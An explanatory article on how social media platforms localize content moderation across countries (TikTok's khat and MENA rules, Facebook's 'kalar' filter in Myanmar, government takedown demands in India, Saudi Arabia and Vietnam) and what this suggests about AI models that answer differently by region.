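# What social media moderation across countries teaches about AI models that behave differently by region

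## What is moderation localization, and what does it have to do with AI models?

Content moderation means deciding which user posts a social media platform keeps up, removes or shows to fewer people, and which lead to penalties. Localization means adapting that work to a country, region or language. A company can adapt the rules themselves, how its staff interpret them, or how people and software enforce them. For example, TikTok allowed creators in Kenya to post about khat, a plant whose leaves and twigs people in East Africa chew as a stimulant, but removed the same content from creators in Tanzania.

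The case comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit. For *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, CDT (2024) interviewed 23 people about content in Kiswahili (Swahili), including 14 current or former moderators working for outside firms in Kenya. One who reviewed videos for TikTok described being told to leave khat alone in Kenyan videos, because Kenya treats it as a cash crop, but to tag it as a drug in Tanzanian ones. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), CDT's comparison of four languages, presents this without qualification as TikTok policy. The evidence is a moderator's account of a confidential instruction, not a TikTok document.

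The two countries' laws make the account plausible. Kenya declared khat an official cash crop in 2016, according to The Conversation's *Khat in Kenya*, and farmers in the growing regions earn more from it than from tea or coffee. Under Tanzania's *Drug Control and Enforcement Act* (2015), as it stood in November 2019, the sentence for trafficking khat on the mainland is thirty years in prison for up to 50 kilograms and life for more than that.

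The difference between Kenya and Tanzania is less clear than an instruction of one line per country made it seem. The governor of Mombasa, on the Kenyan coast, banned a cheap variety of khat in May 2024, and Kenya's president objected. A growers' association quoted in The Standard's *Why Miraa remains in Kenya's drugs law years after being legalised* wants parliament to take the crop off the country's list of drugs. The moderator was also wrong to say that Tanzanians "don't use it". The Citizen's *Hidden in the VIP* describes people consuming khat openly in Dar es Salaam's entertainment venues.

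Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in Swahili, how to start selling khat. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers. For a farmer in Meru, in central Kenya, a useful answer covers buyers, levies and how to keep the leaves fresh. In Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, acting on the same answer could lead to a thirty-year prison sentence. The model can't tell which country the person is in from the language alone, because people speak Swahili in both. It could explain both laws to everyone, ask where the user lives, guess from context, or decline to discuss the subject. Declining would fail a Kenyan farmer whose business is legal. Some of the answer, such as how khat's main stimulant, cathinone, works, should presumably be the same in both countries.

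### The life of a post

Moderation starts with the written rules a platform publishes for its users, such as TikTok's Community Guidelines. Ordinary people will only read short rules, and a short rule against drugs leaves open whether a leaf that farmers sell legally in a neighboring country counts as a drug.

The company settles such questions in internal guidance, the longer instructions it gives to reviewers. Platforms keep this guidance secret, originally to stop users from learning how to get around the rules, but CDT argues that the secrecy has since spread well beyond that purpose. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that the policies were too long to learn in a few days. Training usually lasted two weeks and ended with two easy tests, one on dialect and one on policy.

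Software usually reviews a new video before any person does. Platforms run classifiers, which are programs that score how likely content is to break a rule, alongside keyword filters and tools that match uploads against known forbidden images. Between January and March 2026, TikTok removed more than 184 million videos worldwide, about 0.5 percent of all uploads. Citizen Digital's *TikTok removes 884,591 videos in Kenya over community guideline violations* reports that automated systems made over 178 million of those removals, or nearly 97 percent. In Kenya, TikTok took down 99.7 percent of the removed videos before any user complained.

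Human reviewers handle what remains. Mwakilishi's *TikTok Removes 580,000 Videos in Kenya Over Rule Violations* (2026), covering an earlier TikTok report, lists their tasks as handling appeals, consulting outside experts and dealing with emerging issues. But the moderators in CDT's studies described workloads of 700 to 1,000 items a day, with pay that depended on their pace. Reviewing a thousand items in an eight-hour shift would leave less than thirty seconds for each.

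If the reviewer or the software finds a violation, the platform removes the video, shows it to fewer people, or acts against the account. TikTok banned 108,752 accounts in Kenya in the last quarter of 2025, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. TikTok suspected that many of them belonged to children under 13, so the figure is a poor measure of how often it penalizes speech.

The last step is the appeal. TikTok restored about 8.8 million videos after further review in the first quarter of 2026, according to Interspace Music's *TikTok Removes Over 884,000 Videos in Kenya in Q1 2026*. That is roughly one for every 21 it removed, which probably understates the mistakes because videos whose creators don't appeal may never be counted.

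Moderation can differ between countries at three points along this route. The first is the text of the rule. An Indian social media company told Elswah and colleagues that it forbade criticism of Periyar, a philosopher whom many South Indians revere, in Tamil but not in other Indian languages. The second is interpretation, where the text is the same but the guidance differs. Khat seems to be an example, since the moderator described an instruction about what to tag as a drug. The third is the people and tools that enforce the rule. Two countries can share a rule and its interpretation and still get different results because engineers trained the classifier mostly on one country's language, or because the reviewer cannot understand the other country's users.

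### How a model's behavior is set

An AI model's counterpart to the rulebook is its specification, the developer's written statement of how the model should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that it contains hard rules, which apply no matter what anyone asks for, and defaults, which apply until someone changes them. A "chain of command" ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

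The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. One addition that bears on regional behavior is a default on following relevant social norms, mentioned in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Social norms vary by place, and those on khat differ between Nairobi and Dar es Salaam. OpenAI's separate policy on regional versions, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), lets localization change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

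Training is supposed to make models follow the Spec, but OpenAI gives several reasons why its released models do not fully match it. Training can lag behind a new version of the text, it can teach a model something unintended, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then respond wrongly to a new kind of question. Swahili questions about the khat trade are rare enough that training could easily miss them.

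Instructions added at deployment can also make a model behave differently by region. A business that builds a product on the model can attach its own text to every conversation. For example, a farm-supply firm in Nairobi might write that its users are Kenyan growers and that khat is a legal crop. Users add instructions too, and the product may store memories of earlier conversations. The October Spec has a new subsection on how a model should use such context to work out what people want. As a result, a user who once mentioned living in Mombasa might get a different answer from one who never did.

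The last layer is filters, which are programs outside the model that can check a question or a drafted answer and block it. OpenAI describes this layer only in outline, as monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers around the model, and says the Spec covers the model and not the whole product. The Spec may therefore not explain why a particular answer failed to appear. A filter built from English drug vocabulary might miss *miraa*, a common Kenyan word for khat, or block "khat" in a question from a farmer who only wanted advice on pests.

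All these steps together produce the answer the user sees. The three points at which platforms can treat countries differently have rough equivalents among them. The specification corresponds to the text of the rules, a deployment instruction can supply a local interpretation, and filters do some of the enforcement. Training fits poorly into this comparison because it affects both how the model interprets rules and how reliably it follows them.

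### Errors, and differences that nobody chose

Over-enforcement means removing or penalizing what the rules allow. Most of the videos that TikTok reinstated on review were presumably cases of over-enforcement. Under-enforcement means leaving up what the rules forbid. Elswah and colleagues found people in the Andes who posted in Quechua, a group of indigenous languages, instead of Spanish because platforms often left Quechua unmoderated.

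The second definition does not cover a related complaint from Tamil speakers, who said that platforms ignored caste-based harassment. The platforms' US-based policies did not list caste among the characteristics people are targeted for, so a reviewer who left such a post up may have applied the rule correctly. Better enforcement would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the policy itself.

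Quechua and Tamil are both low-resource languages, meaning they have little digital text or labeled data for training software. The term doesn't depend on how many people speak a language, so Tamil qualifies despite having more than 80 million speakers. According to figures Elswah and colleagues cite, about 64 percent of websites are in English, although only 16 percent of the world's people speak it.

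The last distinction is between intended and unintended regional variation. Intended variation is a difference that someone decided on, like the khat instruction. Unintended variation arises from data, tools or neglect. In an example from the same CDT interviews, the firms in Nairobi that supplied moderators hired almost only Kenyans but gave them Swahili posts from across East Africa, and Tanzanian Swahili differs from Kenyan Swahili. A former moderator recalled guessing at the meaning and then asking a quality analyst, who was also Kenyan. The analyst advised acting on the post anyway and raising it later in training, and the moderator lost points if the guess was wrong.

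CDT concludes from interviews that Tanzanians got worse judgments than Kenyans, though nobody seems to have decided that they should. It has no error rates, so the size of the gap is unknown. Someone had written the khat rule for Tanzania, but the people applying it might not have understood what a Tanzanian was saying about the plant.

The effects of neglect still count as unintended, although neglect can look like a decision, which blurs the boundary a little. A policy lead at a US platform told Elswah and colleagues that the company thought about tailoring enforcement to a language only in a crisis or under government pressure. The company was choosing where staff would spend their attention, and any effect on Tamil posts in ordinary weeks was a by-product of that choice.

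This distinction matters more than the others because a company can publish one rule for everyone and still treat countries very differently. Former moderators, for example, described policies that the company had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, with offensive terms that meant nothing in Quechua. Harmful Quechua posts stayed up because their words had no Spanish equivalent and didn't clearly violate any policy. One major platform's global rules had always applied to Quechua speakers on paper, but it did not bring in moderators who spoke indigenous languages until a few years ago.

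Results alone rarely show which kind of variation produced them. In CDT's survey of 562 frequent social media users, 58 percent of the Tamil respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 22 percent of the Swahili respondents. Poor classifiers or government demands could explain that gap. It could also appear under even enforcement if one group posted more of what the rules forbid. The figures are also self-reported, and the respondents did not all use the same platforms.

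Individual cases are also hard to interpret. When a khat video disappears in Tanzania, its creator cannot tell whether the removal followed an instruction or was a mistake, because the guidance is secret. If a chatbot refuses to discuss khat with a user in Dar es Salaam but discusses it freely with one in Nairobi, the cause might be a deliberate policy, a developer's added instruction, an imprecise filter or limited training data in Swahili. OpenAI argues that a public specification helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". It does help where the text is specific, but a default about relevant social norms would not show whether the khat refusal was intended.

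The remedy depends on whether someone chose the difference. People can argue with a company's decision, and the company can defend or reverse it. If nobody chose the difference, there is no decision to dispute, and someone has to measure the difference before anyone can repair it.

Social media companies have spent more than fifteen years on both problems, and AI developers now face versions of them. Which of the platforms' practices and failures carry over to setting a model's behavior in different regions, and which carry over to auditing whether a model treats people in different countries as its developer says it does?

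## Did platforms write one rulebook or many?

The largest platforms each published one rulebook, but some applied different versions of it in different places. Elswah and colleagues compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of northwest Africa), Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, and identified three approaches. Meta, X and YouTube take a global approach, with the same policies for every user apart from temporary regional changes during elections and crises. TikTok, Reddit, Quora and the Indian network ShareChat take a local approach, adjusting some policies to the culture of a region or country. JamiiForums, a discussion site in Tanzania, takes a multi-country approach, in which people who know a country judge its posts by that country's norms.

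These categories rest largely on interviews, since the internal guidance is secret. They also overlap, because Meta, which counts as global, keeps a list of slurs for each country, and TikTok, which counts as local, has worldwide guidelines. The two companies differ mainly in how much they let their rules vary from place to place. Meta varied its lists of slurs, while TikTok also varied how much of a woman's arm a video could show.

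### The case for a single policy

Much of the argument for one policy is practical. A company that hosts billions of posts can apply the same principles to all of them, moderators need to learn only one set of interpretations, and policy staff who find a mistake can correct it once. Platform representatives also appealed to fairness, telling Elswah and colleagues that people in different regions who post about the same news event should get the same treatment. They also saw uniform rules as a defense against authoritarian governments, because an official can't ask a company to edit its national policy if it doesn't have one.

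The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) quotes a former policy employee at one of these companies as saying that it is "simpler for the company to have one version of a policy", and simplest to make it the strictest version that a major market such as Europe requires. By this account, European rather than Moroccan lawmakers shaped the rules that users in Morocco follow.

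According to a former Meta employee, the company built its list of dangerous individuals and organizations by combining the US government's list of specially designated nationals, the organizations those people run, and the equivalent EU and UK lists. Critics have said Meta's list is biased against Muslims and Arabs. The employee didn't dispute the bias and traced it to the government lists.

That weakens the claim that uniform rules prevent government interference. A single policy may well make it harder for a small country to obtain a special rule, but in this case it applied the foreign policy of three Western powers to users everywhere. Elswah and colleagues leave open whether the global approach prevents such interference.

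### TikTok's regional rules

TikTok localized its moderation partly to grow. People who spoke to the Center for Democracy & Technology said the company wanted less restrictive moderation to build an audience in the Global South. It divided the Middle East and North Africa (MENA) into three sub-regions, each with its own slur list, policies and cultural rules. Moderators worked on one or more sub-regions.

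| Sub-region | Countries | Video of a woman in short sleeves |
|---|---|---|
| MENA 1 | Lebanon, Egypt, Palestine, Syria | Allowed |
| MENA 2 | Sudan, Yemen, the Gulf states | Removed |
| MENA 3 | Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania, Libya | Allowed |

A moderator would remove a video from a Gulf country but leave up the same video from Tunisia. Another moderator, who worked for an outside firm, had to measure how many centimeters of cleavage a video showed and check which country's limit applied. TikTok also varied its rules on violence and animal cruelty. In East Africa, the rules differed between individual countries, as with khat in Kenya and Tanzania.

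Local rules could also be looser than global ones. A moderator in Kenya told CDT about an exemption for cultural practices, which covered festival videos of women dancing bare-breasted with red ochre on their skin. In South Africa, the annual Zulu Reed Dance is accepted locally but breaks many companies' nudity policies, according to *How to Moderate Cleavage on Social Media?* (Elswah, 2024). A platform with one nudity rule has to remove such videos, write an exception for everyone, or allow more nudity.

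A zone that covers Sudan, Yemen and the whole of the Gulf is too broad to call "local". By the time of the interviews in 2024, TikTok had merged MENA 1 with MENA 2. Unless moderators kept applying the old split within the new region, the merger either extended the Gulf's sleeve rule to women in Lebanon or lifted it for women in the Gulf, even though the culture in both places was the same as before.

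As moderators described it, TikTok's sleeve rule also depended on where a video came from, not who was watching. It restricted what people in the Gulf could post. A rule meant to spare Gulf viewers images they might find offensive would have hidden the Tunisian video from them too. Perhaps the app mostly showed users videos from their own region, so the two designs would have had similar effects.

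The moderators repeatedly told Elswah and colleagues that they forgot which interpretation belonged to which region, and many could not recall the details during the interviews. Because TikTok's policies were not clear enough, experienced moderators wrote their own list of interpretations for new colleagues. One described constantly updating a spreadsheet of slurs, organizations and flags to keep up with TikTok's changing interpretations.

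Reviewers also had only 20 seconds to a minute to decide on each video, so they could easily apply the Gulf rule to a Tunisian video by mistake. TikTok had chosen to treat the two regions differently, but any removals caused by such mistakes were unintended. How often this happened is unknown.

### What leaked in 2019, and what TikTok changed

In September 2019 The Guardian reported on leaked copies of TikTok's moderation guidelines. The company had general rules, a stricter set for countries it considered conservative, and further rules for individual countries. The rules for Turkey were the strictest. Dazed reports that they banned content related to Kurdish separatism, criticism of President Erdoğan, and many kinds of content about homosexuality, including same-sex couples holding hands, news about gay groups and slogans for gay rights. According to PinkNews' *TikTok censored all positive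 LGBT content in countries deemed conservative* (2019), the guidelines also banned alcohol and depictions of "non-Islamic gods".

Most of this went beyond what Turkish law required and reflected TikTok's own idea of what a conservative country would tolerate. Homosexuality has never been illegal in Turkey, and people there can legally drink alcohol and depict other religions' gods.

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, replied that it had already scrapped the documents in May 2019. Its statement, reprinted in Business Insider's *Internal documents showed TikTok censoring topics that would anger China*, called them a "blunt approach to minimising conflict" from the app's early days. ByteDance said it had since begun giving more of the work to local teams who understood each market. It also said the replacement guidelines did not refer to specific countries or issues (Tubefilter, 2019). A spokesperson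 told The Daily Dot that the rules on LGBTQ content in Turkey were no longer in use and that TikTok now had "a more robust localised approach".

TikTok responded to the scandal about its local rules with more localization. In January 2020 it published longer community guidelines with ten categories of forbidden content. Music Ally's *TikTok clarifies its community guidelines after censorship row* (2020) quotes the announcement, which described the global guidelines as a basis that regional and country teams "localise and implement in accordance with local laws and norms". The public knew that local versions existed but could not see what they contained.

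It is hard to tell how much changed inside the company. *TikTok and WeChat*, a 2020 policy brief, found that censorship was still affecting discussion of LGBTQ+ issues on TikTok. The leaked documents had limited visible cleavage to one third of its length, and moderators were still describing measurements to researchers years later. Their accounts of sleeves and khat are also hard to reconcile with guidelines that name no countries. The most likely explanation is that ByteDance was describing its main guidelines, while the regional teams kept the country rules in their own guidance. If so, the statement was accurate but gave users little information about the rules that applied to them.

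The details moderators gave may be out of date. In August 2025, Grover (2025), in *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines*, said that TikTok's new guidelines explained more about how policies apply in different regions. TikTok then announced another version for September 24, 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026). A bigger change came in January 2026, when ByteDance completed a deal for a separate American joint venture. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would set moderation policies for US users. Pressure from the US government, far more than cultural fit, led to that split.

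### Where a single policy fails

A global rulebook can go wrong in its text, in its translation, and in how a company decides what needs fixing. Tamil users complained about a gap in the text. They said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because US-based policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Elswah and colleagues don't say which platforms the users meant, so the complaint may not be true of every platform.

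A company can repair that omission without writing a separate rulebook for India. It can add caste to the list for everyone without harming users in Norway. Under its April 2024 guidelines, TikTok could protect further attributes when it had regional information, for instance from a local nongovernmental organization (TikTok, 2024). The rule stays global while local knowledge helps determine which attributes it covers, though this depends on someone local knowing whom to tell.

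The failure in Quechua came from translating from English by way of Spanish. The ban on offensive speech may have been sound in principle, but moderators with seconds to decide work from examples. The Quechua speakers who could have supplied better examples had little power to change the policy.

The third failure is in what a company notices, and it is the hardest to repair from outside. The US policy lead whose team considered a language only in a crisis or under government pressure called this a "coverage model". *Lost in Translation* (Iyer, 2025), a summary of CDT's Tamil research, adds that platforms often machine-translated posts into English without telling reviewers the original language. A reviewer who doesn't know a post was written in Tamil can't notice that a Tamil rule is missing.

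The coverage model also undercuts the best argument for uniformity, the companies' claim that one policy helped them resist governments. At this company, only a crisis or government pressure could make the policy team pay attention to a language, and users who faced caste abuse in an ordinary week had neither.

### The Tanzanian alternative

JamiiForums began in 2006 as JamboForums. It is a nonprofit that combines moderation with journalism, and according to New_ Public it is renaming itself JamiiAfrica. Rwandans review posts from Rwanda, because they know what people there are talking about. Software only removes spam and insults and, when several users report a post, takes it down until a moderator makes the final decision.

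On paper, JamiiForums' approach is close to TikTok's in East Africa, where the khat rule also followed national borders. They differ mostly in who applied the rules. TikTok's contractor gave Tanzanian videos to Kenyan moderators, whereas JamiiForums looks for moderators from the country in question.

A member of the JamiiForums team told CDT that many state actors demand removals and that the site refuses when it understands the local reasons behind the complaint. Someone who knows why an official dislikes a post is better placed to refuse than a reviewer abroad working from a translation. This contradicts the usual argument that local rules leave a platform open to government pressure.

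Digital rights activists praised JamiiForums in the interviews, but praise is weaker evidence than a count of errors, and some of the description comes from the site's own staff. Size is also a difficulty, because the site has around three million users a day and its method needs a lot of human labor. Indian companies that localized for Tamil met the same obstacle. According to Iyer, cost was their biggest problem, and their results depended heavily on users who knew the language and flagged bad posts.

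### One rule, with a list of slurs for each market

Many companies keep one rule against hate speech but give moderators or software a separate list of slurs for each market. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, Meta updates its country lists frequently but does not otherwise apply its policies differently by region.

It makes sense to enforce a shared rule with local word lists. A ban on attacking people for their ethnicity can be the same everywhere, but the words people use for such attacks differ. Even one word list for a whole language is too coarse. Mwanaspoti's *Why Kiswahili content moderation is nightmare for social media giants* cites the Swahili word *shoga*, which can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more likely means "gay" in Kenya.

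Facebook's moderation in Myanmar showed how badly a word list can work without context. In May 2017, Facebook began removing posts that contained "kalar" and suspending the people who wrote them. It had a serious reason to act, because Buddhist nationalists had turned the word into a slur against Muslims. But the word also refers to foreigners in general, and most often to people of Indian origin.

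But "kalar" is also part of many ordinary Burmese words. *Kalar pae* is a kind of lentil or split pea, *kalar htaing* is a chair, and WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* mentions a spicy chili called *kala-awe thee*. Facebook barred one man who joked about eating bean soup in a chair. Another man, Aung Kaung Myat, told Frontier Myanmar (*Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*) that he could not post, like or share for 24 hours after writing that Facebook was deleting posts containing the word.

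Users soon began testing the filter for fun. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) includes screenshots of the posts they lost. One, which has nothing to do with foreigners, translates as "So if you are a doctor, do you cure people?" In Burmese script, the verb "cure" followed by the question particle has the same letters as "kalar". No Burmese reader would confuse the two, so software that matches strings of letters probably removed the post.

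Facebook's spokeswoman told Rappler that its teams processed millions of reports a week and "sometimes make mistakes". The ban would cause the same error every time someone mentioned a chair, though her reply makes the removals sound like isolated mistakes. A government spokesman said that Myanmar had not asked for the ban. Users directed much of their anger at local volunteers who had been helping Facebook find dangerous content, because they assumed the volunteers were behind the ban.

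Facebook's stated policy should have prevented this. *Who Owns a Word?*, from the digital rights group EFF, cites a post in which Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president, explained that moderators need context to judge whether a word is hate speech. EFF had also seen Facebook remove posts with "dyke", an English slur that many lesbians have reclaimed. So word lists also cause problems in languages a company knows well. But in English, many Facebook employees would have immediately noticed an error like the deletion of posts about chairs.

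### Whose norms should count?

The main objection to local rules is that "local norms" usually means the norms of whoever already holds power there. Elswah warns that such rules can restrict users who want to challenge local customs, and the larger CDT comparison lists speech about LGBTQ issues, politics and women's rights as most at risk. The leaked Turkish rules are better evidence for this than any interview, because they favored the president over his critics and conservative opinion over gay people, even though homosexuality was legal in Turkey.

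The Indian company's rule on Periyar, from the previous section, had a similar effect on a smaller scale. It stopped people from criticizing him in Tamil, the language of many who revere him and presumably of many who have reason to argue about his legacy. A critic could write the same thing in Hindi, but fewer of the people concerned would read it.

Defenders of local rules reply that a global rulebook also has norms, mostly American ones, and there is good evidence for this. Elswah and colleagues found that many global policies originated in US law and custom, while others drew loosely on international human rights documents. Moderators in the Maghreb had to approve content they considered immodest, because an American platform's policy permitted it. TikTok makes the same argument for its own regional applications of its guidelines in *Community Principles* (2023), saying they keep it from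 imposing one region's values on another.

The reply works better in some cases than in others. A platform that leaves up a video of a woman in a low neckline imposes on viewers who would prefer not to see it, but they can scroll past, and nobody has to dress as she does. If the platform removes a video for short sleeves, the woman who made it loses her chance to speak. American norms do more serious damage when they forbid something harmless, like the Reed Dance, or fail to protect someone, as with caste. Local knowledge can correct both problems without silencing a minority.

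Much of the disagreement comes from treating local knowledge and local norms as the same thing. Facebook needed people who knew that *kalar htaing* is a chair. It did not need to ask whether most people in Myanmar found the slur *kalar* acceptable, and a rule that followed majority opinion there could have left Muslims worse off. JamiiForums uses its knowledge of Tanzania and Rwanda partly to refuse what officials there want. Moderators need local knowledge to apply almost any rule well, but a platform that defers to a local majority has to justify doing so each time.

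Khat is a harder case because Tanzania restricts it through criminal law, with long prison sentences, and not just as a matter of taste. But a ban on selling khat doesn't settle whether people may show or discuss it in a video.

TikTok's stated answer to the objection is to combine respect for local context with "a baseline of internationally recognized human rights". Such a baseline would rule out the old Turkish section on homosexuality, and probably the ban on women's bare forearms too. In the same document, TikTok promised to be open about when it puts local context ahead of consistency. Yet the public learned about the forearm ban from moderators, and a woman in Kuwait whose video disappeared would have had no published rule to compare with the baseline.

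## What did platforms do when governments demanded local limits?

When a government objects to a post that a company's global rules allow, the company usually geoblocks the post, hiding it only from users in that country. In December 2025, Delhi Police told Meta to take down two AI-generated videos of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the businessman Gautam Adani. The opposition Congress party had posted them on Instagram and Facebook. Scroll.in reports that Meta found no violation of its own rules but restricted both videos in India anyway.

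People in other countries could still watch the geoblocked videos. A geoblock depends on where the viewer is, whereas TikTok's rule on sleeves depended on where the video came from. Newslaundry (2026) describes Indian orders against accounts that people run from abroad. Under a geoblock, those people lose their Indian audience but keep the rest.

### From the request to the notice

Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes the company's procedure. A request may come from a ministry, a regulator or a court, and members of the public can also report a post as unlawful. Meta's policy staff first compare the post with the Community Standards, its global rules. If they remove it under those rules, it disappears for everyone. Meta then informs the authority and the user, and the process ends.

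If the post passes, Meta's lawyers check whether the request is valid and whether the post breaks local law, and they can reject the request at this point. If they don't, the company carries out human rights due diligence, its process for finding and reducing harm to people's rights. Staff ask whether the law is clear and fair, whether the government has a legitimate aim, whether the restriction is necessary, and whether a narrower one would do.

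The fifth and last question in the test covers "external risks", which include danger to users, fines, arrests of employees, and the chance that the government will block or slow Meta's services. The first four questions are about whether the restriction is justified, while the fifth is largely about the consequences of refusing. Those consequences seem to have decided the Congress case. Meta told Lumen, a Harvard project that collects takedown requests, that refusing would put its local staff at risk of criminal penalties. Meta also risked losing its safe harbor, the legal immunity a platform has for what its users post.

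When Meta does act, it hides the post in that country and notifies both the person who wrote it and anyone there who tries to open it. Meta may also appeal the order or publish a copy. According to Meta, most notices name the authority behind the request, but those in India, Hong Kong and five Latin American countries do not, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. Meta advises users to ask the regulator whether they can appeal, but someone in India may not know which regulator to ask because the notice doesn't name it.

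### Why the first check matters

In August 2026, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles on Facebook and Instagram under the country's cybercrime law. Their content included political satire, reporting on regional conflicts, and material the authorities considered offensive to religion. Meta's *Case studies* records that the company removed 92 of them for breaking the Community Standards and blocked the other 91 in Saudi Arabia, so Saudi users lost access to all 183.

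Meta removed the 92 worldwide and leaves them out of its count of local-law restrictions. It does not explain which rules they broke. Some may have been scams or threats that Meta would have removed no matter who reported them. Still, Saudi officials chose which accounts Meta examined, and that choice affected what readers in other countries could see.

Automattic, the company behind the blogging services WordPress.com and Tumblr, reports both kinds of removal, and its figures suggest how much such a count can miss. In the first half of 2025 it received 171 government demands. It removed content for breaking its own policies in 85 percent of them, and solely because of the demand in 4 percent, or about seven demands, all from Russia and Turkey. South Korea sent 24 demands naming 3,510 sites, and all 24 led to removals under Automattic's own policies, so a count like Meta's would leave South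 Korea out.

The order of the steps also gives officials a reason to cite the platform's rules instead of their own law. An official who persuades a reviewer that a post breaks the Community Standards gets it removed worldwide, without the legal and human rights reviews that a request under local law must pass to get a geoblock. Meta says in *Global restrictions* that it strongly opposes legal orders for worldwide removal and pursues every available appeal against them. But that policy covers only legal demands, so it doesn't apply when officials get a post removed worldwide under the Community Standards.

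There is a good reason for the first check. If police report a video of child abuse, Meta should remove it everywhere, not just hide it in one country. But the check works badly when a rule is vague or when the people and software applying it make mistakes. Facebook's filter in Myanmar once flagged posts about chairs as hate speech, so a finding that a post broke the rules is not always good evidence that it did.

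### Vietnam got part of what it wanted

In two demands in August 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles that belonged to activists and overseas political organizations critical of the government. Meta found no violation of its rules, but it temporarily restricted 23 of them in Vietnam and took no action on the other 77.

The ministry also told Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based network, to show fewer people discussion of a 2025 traffic incident. Meta dropped the related topics from the app's trending list in Vietnam, but users could still find the posts in their feeds and through search. Meta said it did this to keep Threads available in the country.

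Meta had reason to take that threat seriously, because in 2020 Vietnamese telecom companies slowed traffic to Facebook until it agreed to restrict more posts critical of the state. The 2026 outcome shows that a company under such a threat can still bargain. But Meta doesn't say how it chose the 23 pages. They may have broken Vietnamese law more clearly than the others, or the ministry may have cared about them most.

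### India moved from single posts to automatic blocking

India's government can get a post blocked in two ways. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets it issue blocking orders, subject to written reasons and other safeguards. Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform loses its safe harbor if it fails to act quickly on material the government has flagged. Officials flag material through a portal called Sahyog.

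X went to court, arguing that officials were using the second section to issue blocking orders without the safeguards of the first. The Karnataka High Court dismissed its case in September 2025. X appealed, and the legal question is still open more than a year after the dismissal. According to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*, India's Supreme Court paused the appeal and three related cases on July 22, 2026, after the government asked to have them transferred there. The Bombay High Court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely, as Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports. In August, X was also asking the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

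Since February 20, 2026, the Indian government has given platforms three hours to comply with a takedown order, down from 36, and required them to automatically block identical copies of flagged content. Fathima Zahra H reports in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items on Facebook and Instagram in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,400 in the previous six months. Meta said that most of the restrictions came from automated compliance and that the number of individual orders had not risen to match.

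The government's figures fit that explanation. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, reports that the government's press office counted about 298,000 web addresses that authorities sent for takedown between March and July. Even if all of them had been on Facebook or Instagram, they would equal less than 6 percent of the items Meta restricted between January and June. The periods don't match exactly, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

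Some of the removed posts were ordinary politics and journalism. In August 2026, the youth wing of India's Congress party and another opposition party, Aam Aadmi, complained that Instagram kept removing their posts. The Wire, a news site, lost posts about a court hearing in the United States within hours of publishing them. Instagram repeatedly removed an Alt News post that mentioned Burhan Wani, a Kashmiri militant who died in 2016. Alt News asked Meta whether it kept a list of forbidden words and had received no reply by publication.

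Meta briefly restricted a post by Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The technology ministry summoned Meta's executives, and the company apologized for what it called an operational error, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Apologises To India For Restricting PM Modi's Post*. Around the same time, police in Hyderabad opened a case against Meta's India head, Arun Srinivas, over AI-generated videos of Modi that users had posted. OECD's *Meta India Head Investigated Over AI-Generated Videos of PM Modi* (2026) also lists several of those users as suspects.

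Meta was thus in trouble for both over-enforcement and under-enforcement, but the risks are unequal. An employee may face prosecution if Meta leaves up a video that mocks the prime minister, while a student whose protest video is wrongly removed gets a generic notice. A company that tunes its automated system to avoid under-enforcement will wrongly remove many posts.

The government rejects parts of this account. In News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026), the government's fact-checking unit says it is misleading to claim that Meta automated its blocking to meet the three-hour deadline, or that blocks surged during the protests. The unit attributes about 82 percent of the addresses to state governments. The press office also says that Sahyog's direct connection to Meta's systems dates from 2025 and that Meta asked for it.

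Meta mentions the automation in its own notices to users, so there is little doubt that it exists. It is less clear whether anyone at Meta looks at a newly flagged post before it is removed. The Indian Express, which Alt News cites, reported that the connection allows removal without separate human review. Even with a reviewer, three hours is very little time for a legal check and a five-part human rights test.

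### Fines under European law

Democracies with independent courts also demand local limits. Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove plainly unlawful posts. Companies that systematically failed to comply faced fines of up to 50 million euros. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since largely replaced the German law.

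Meta (2025) explains in a transparency report on Facebook that the DSA allows a national court or administrative authority to order a platform to act against illegal content. The order has to rest on EU law or on national law that complies with it. A German official therefore has to satisfy two sets of law, one more than an official in Delhi or Riyadh does.

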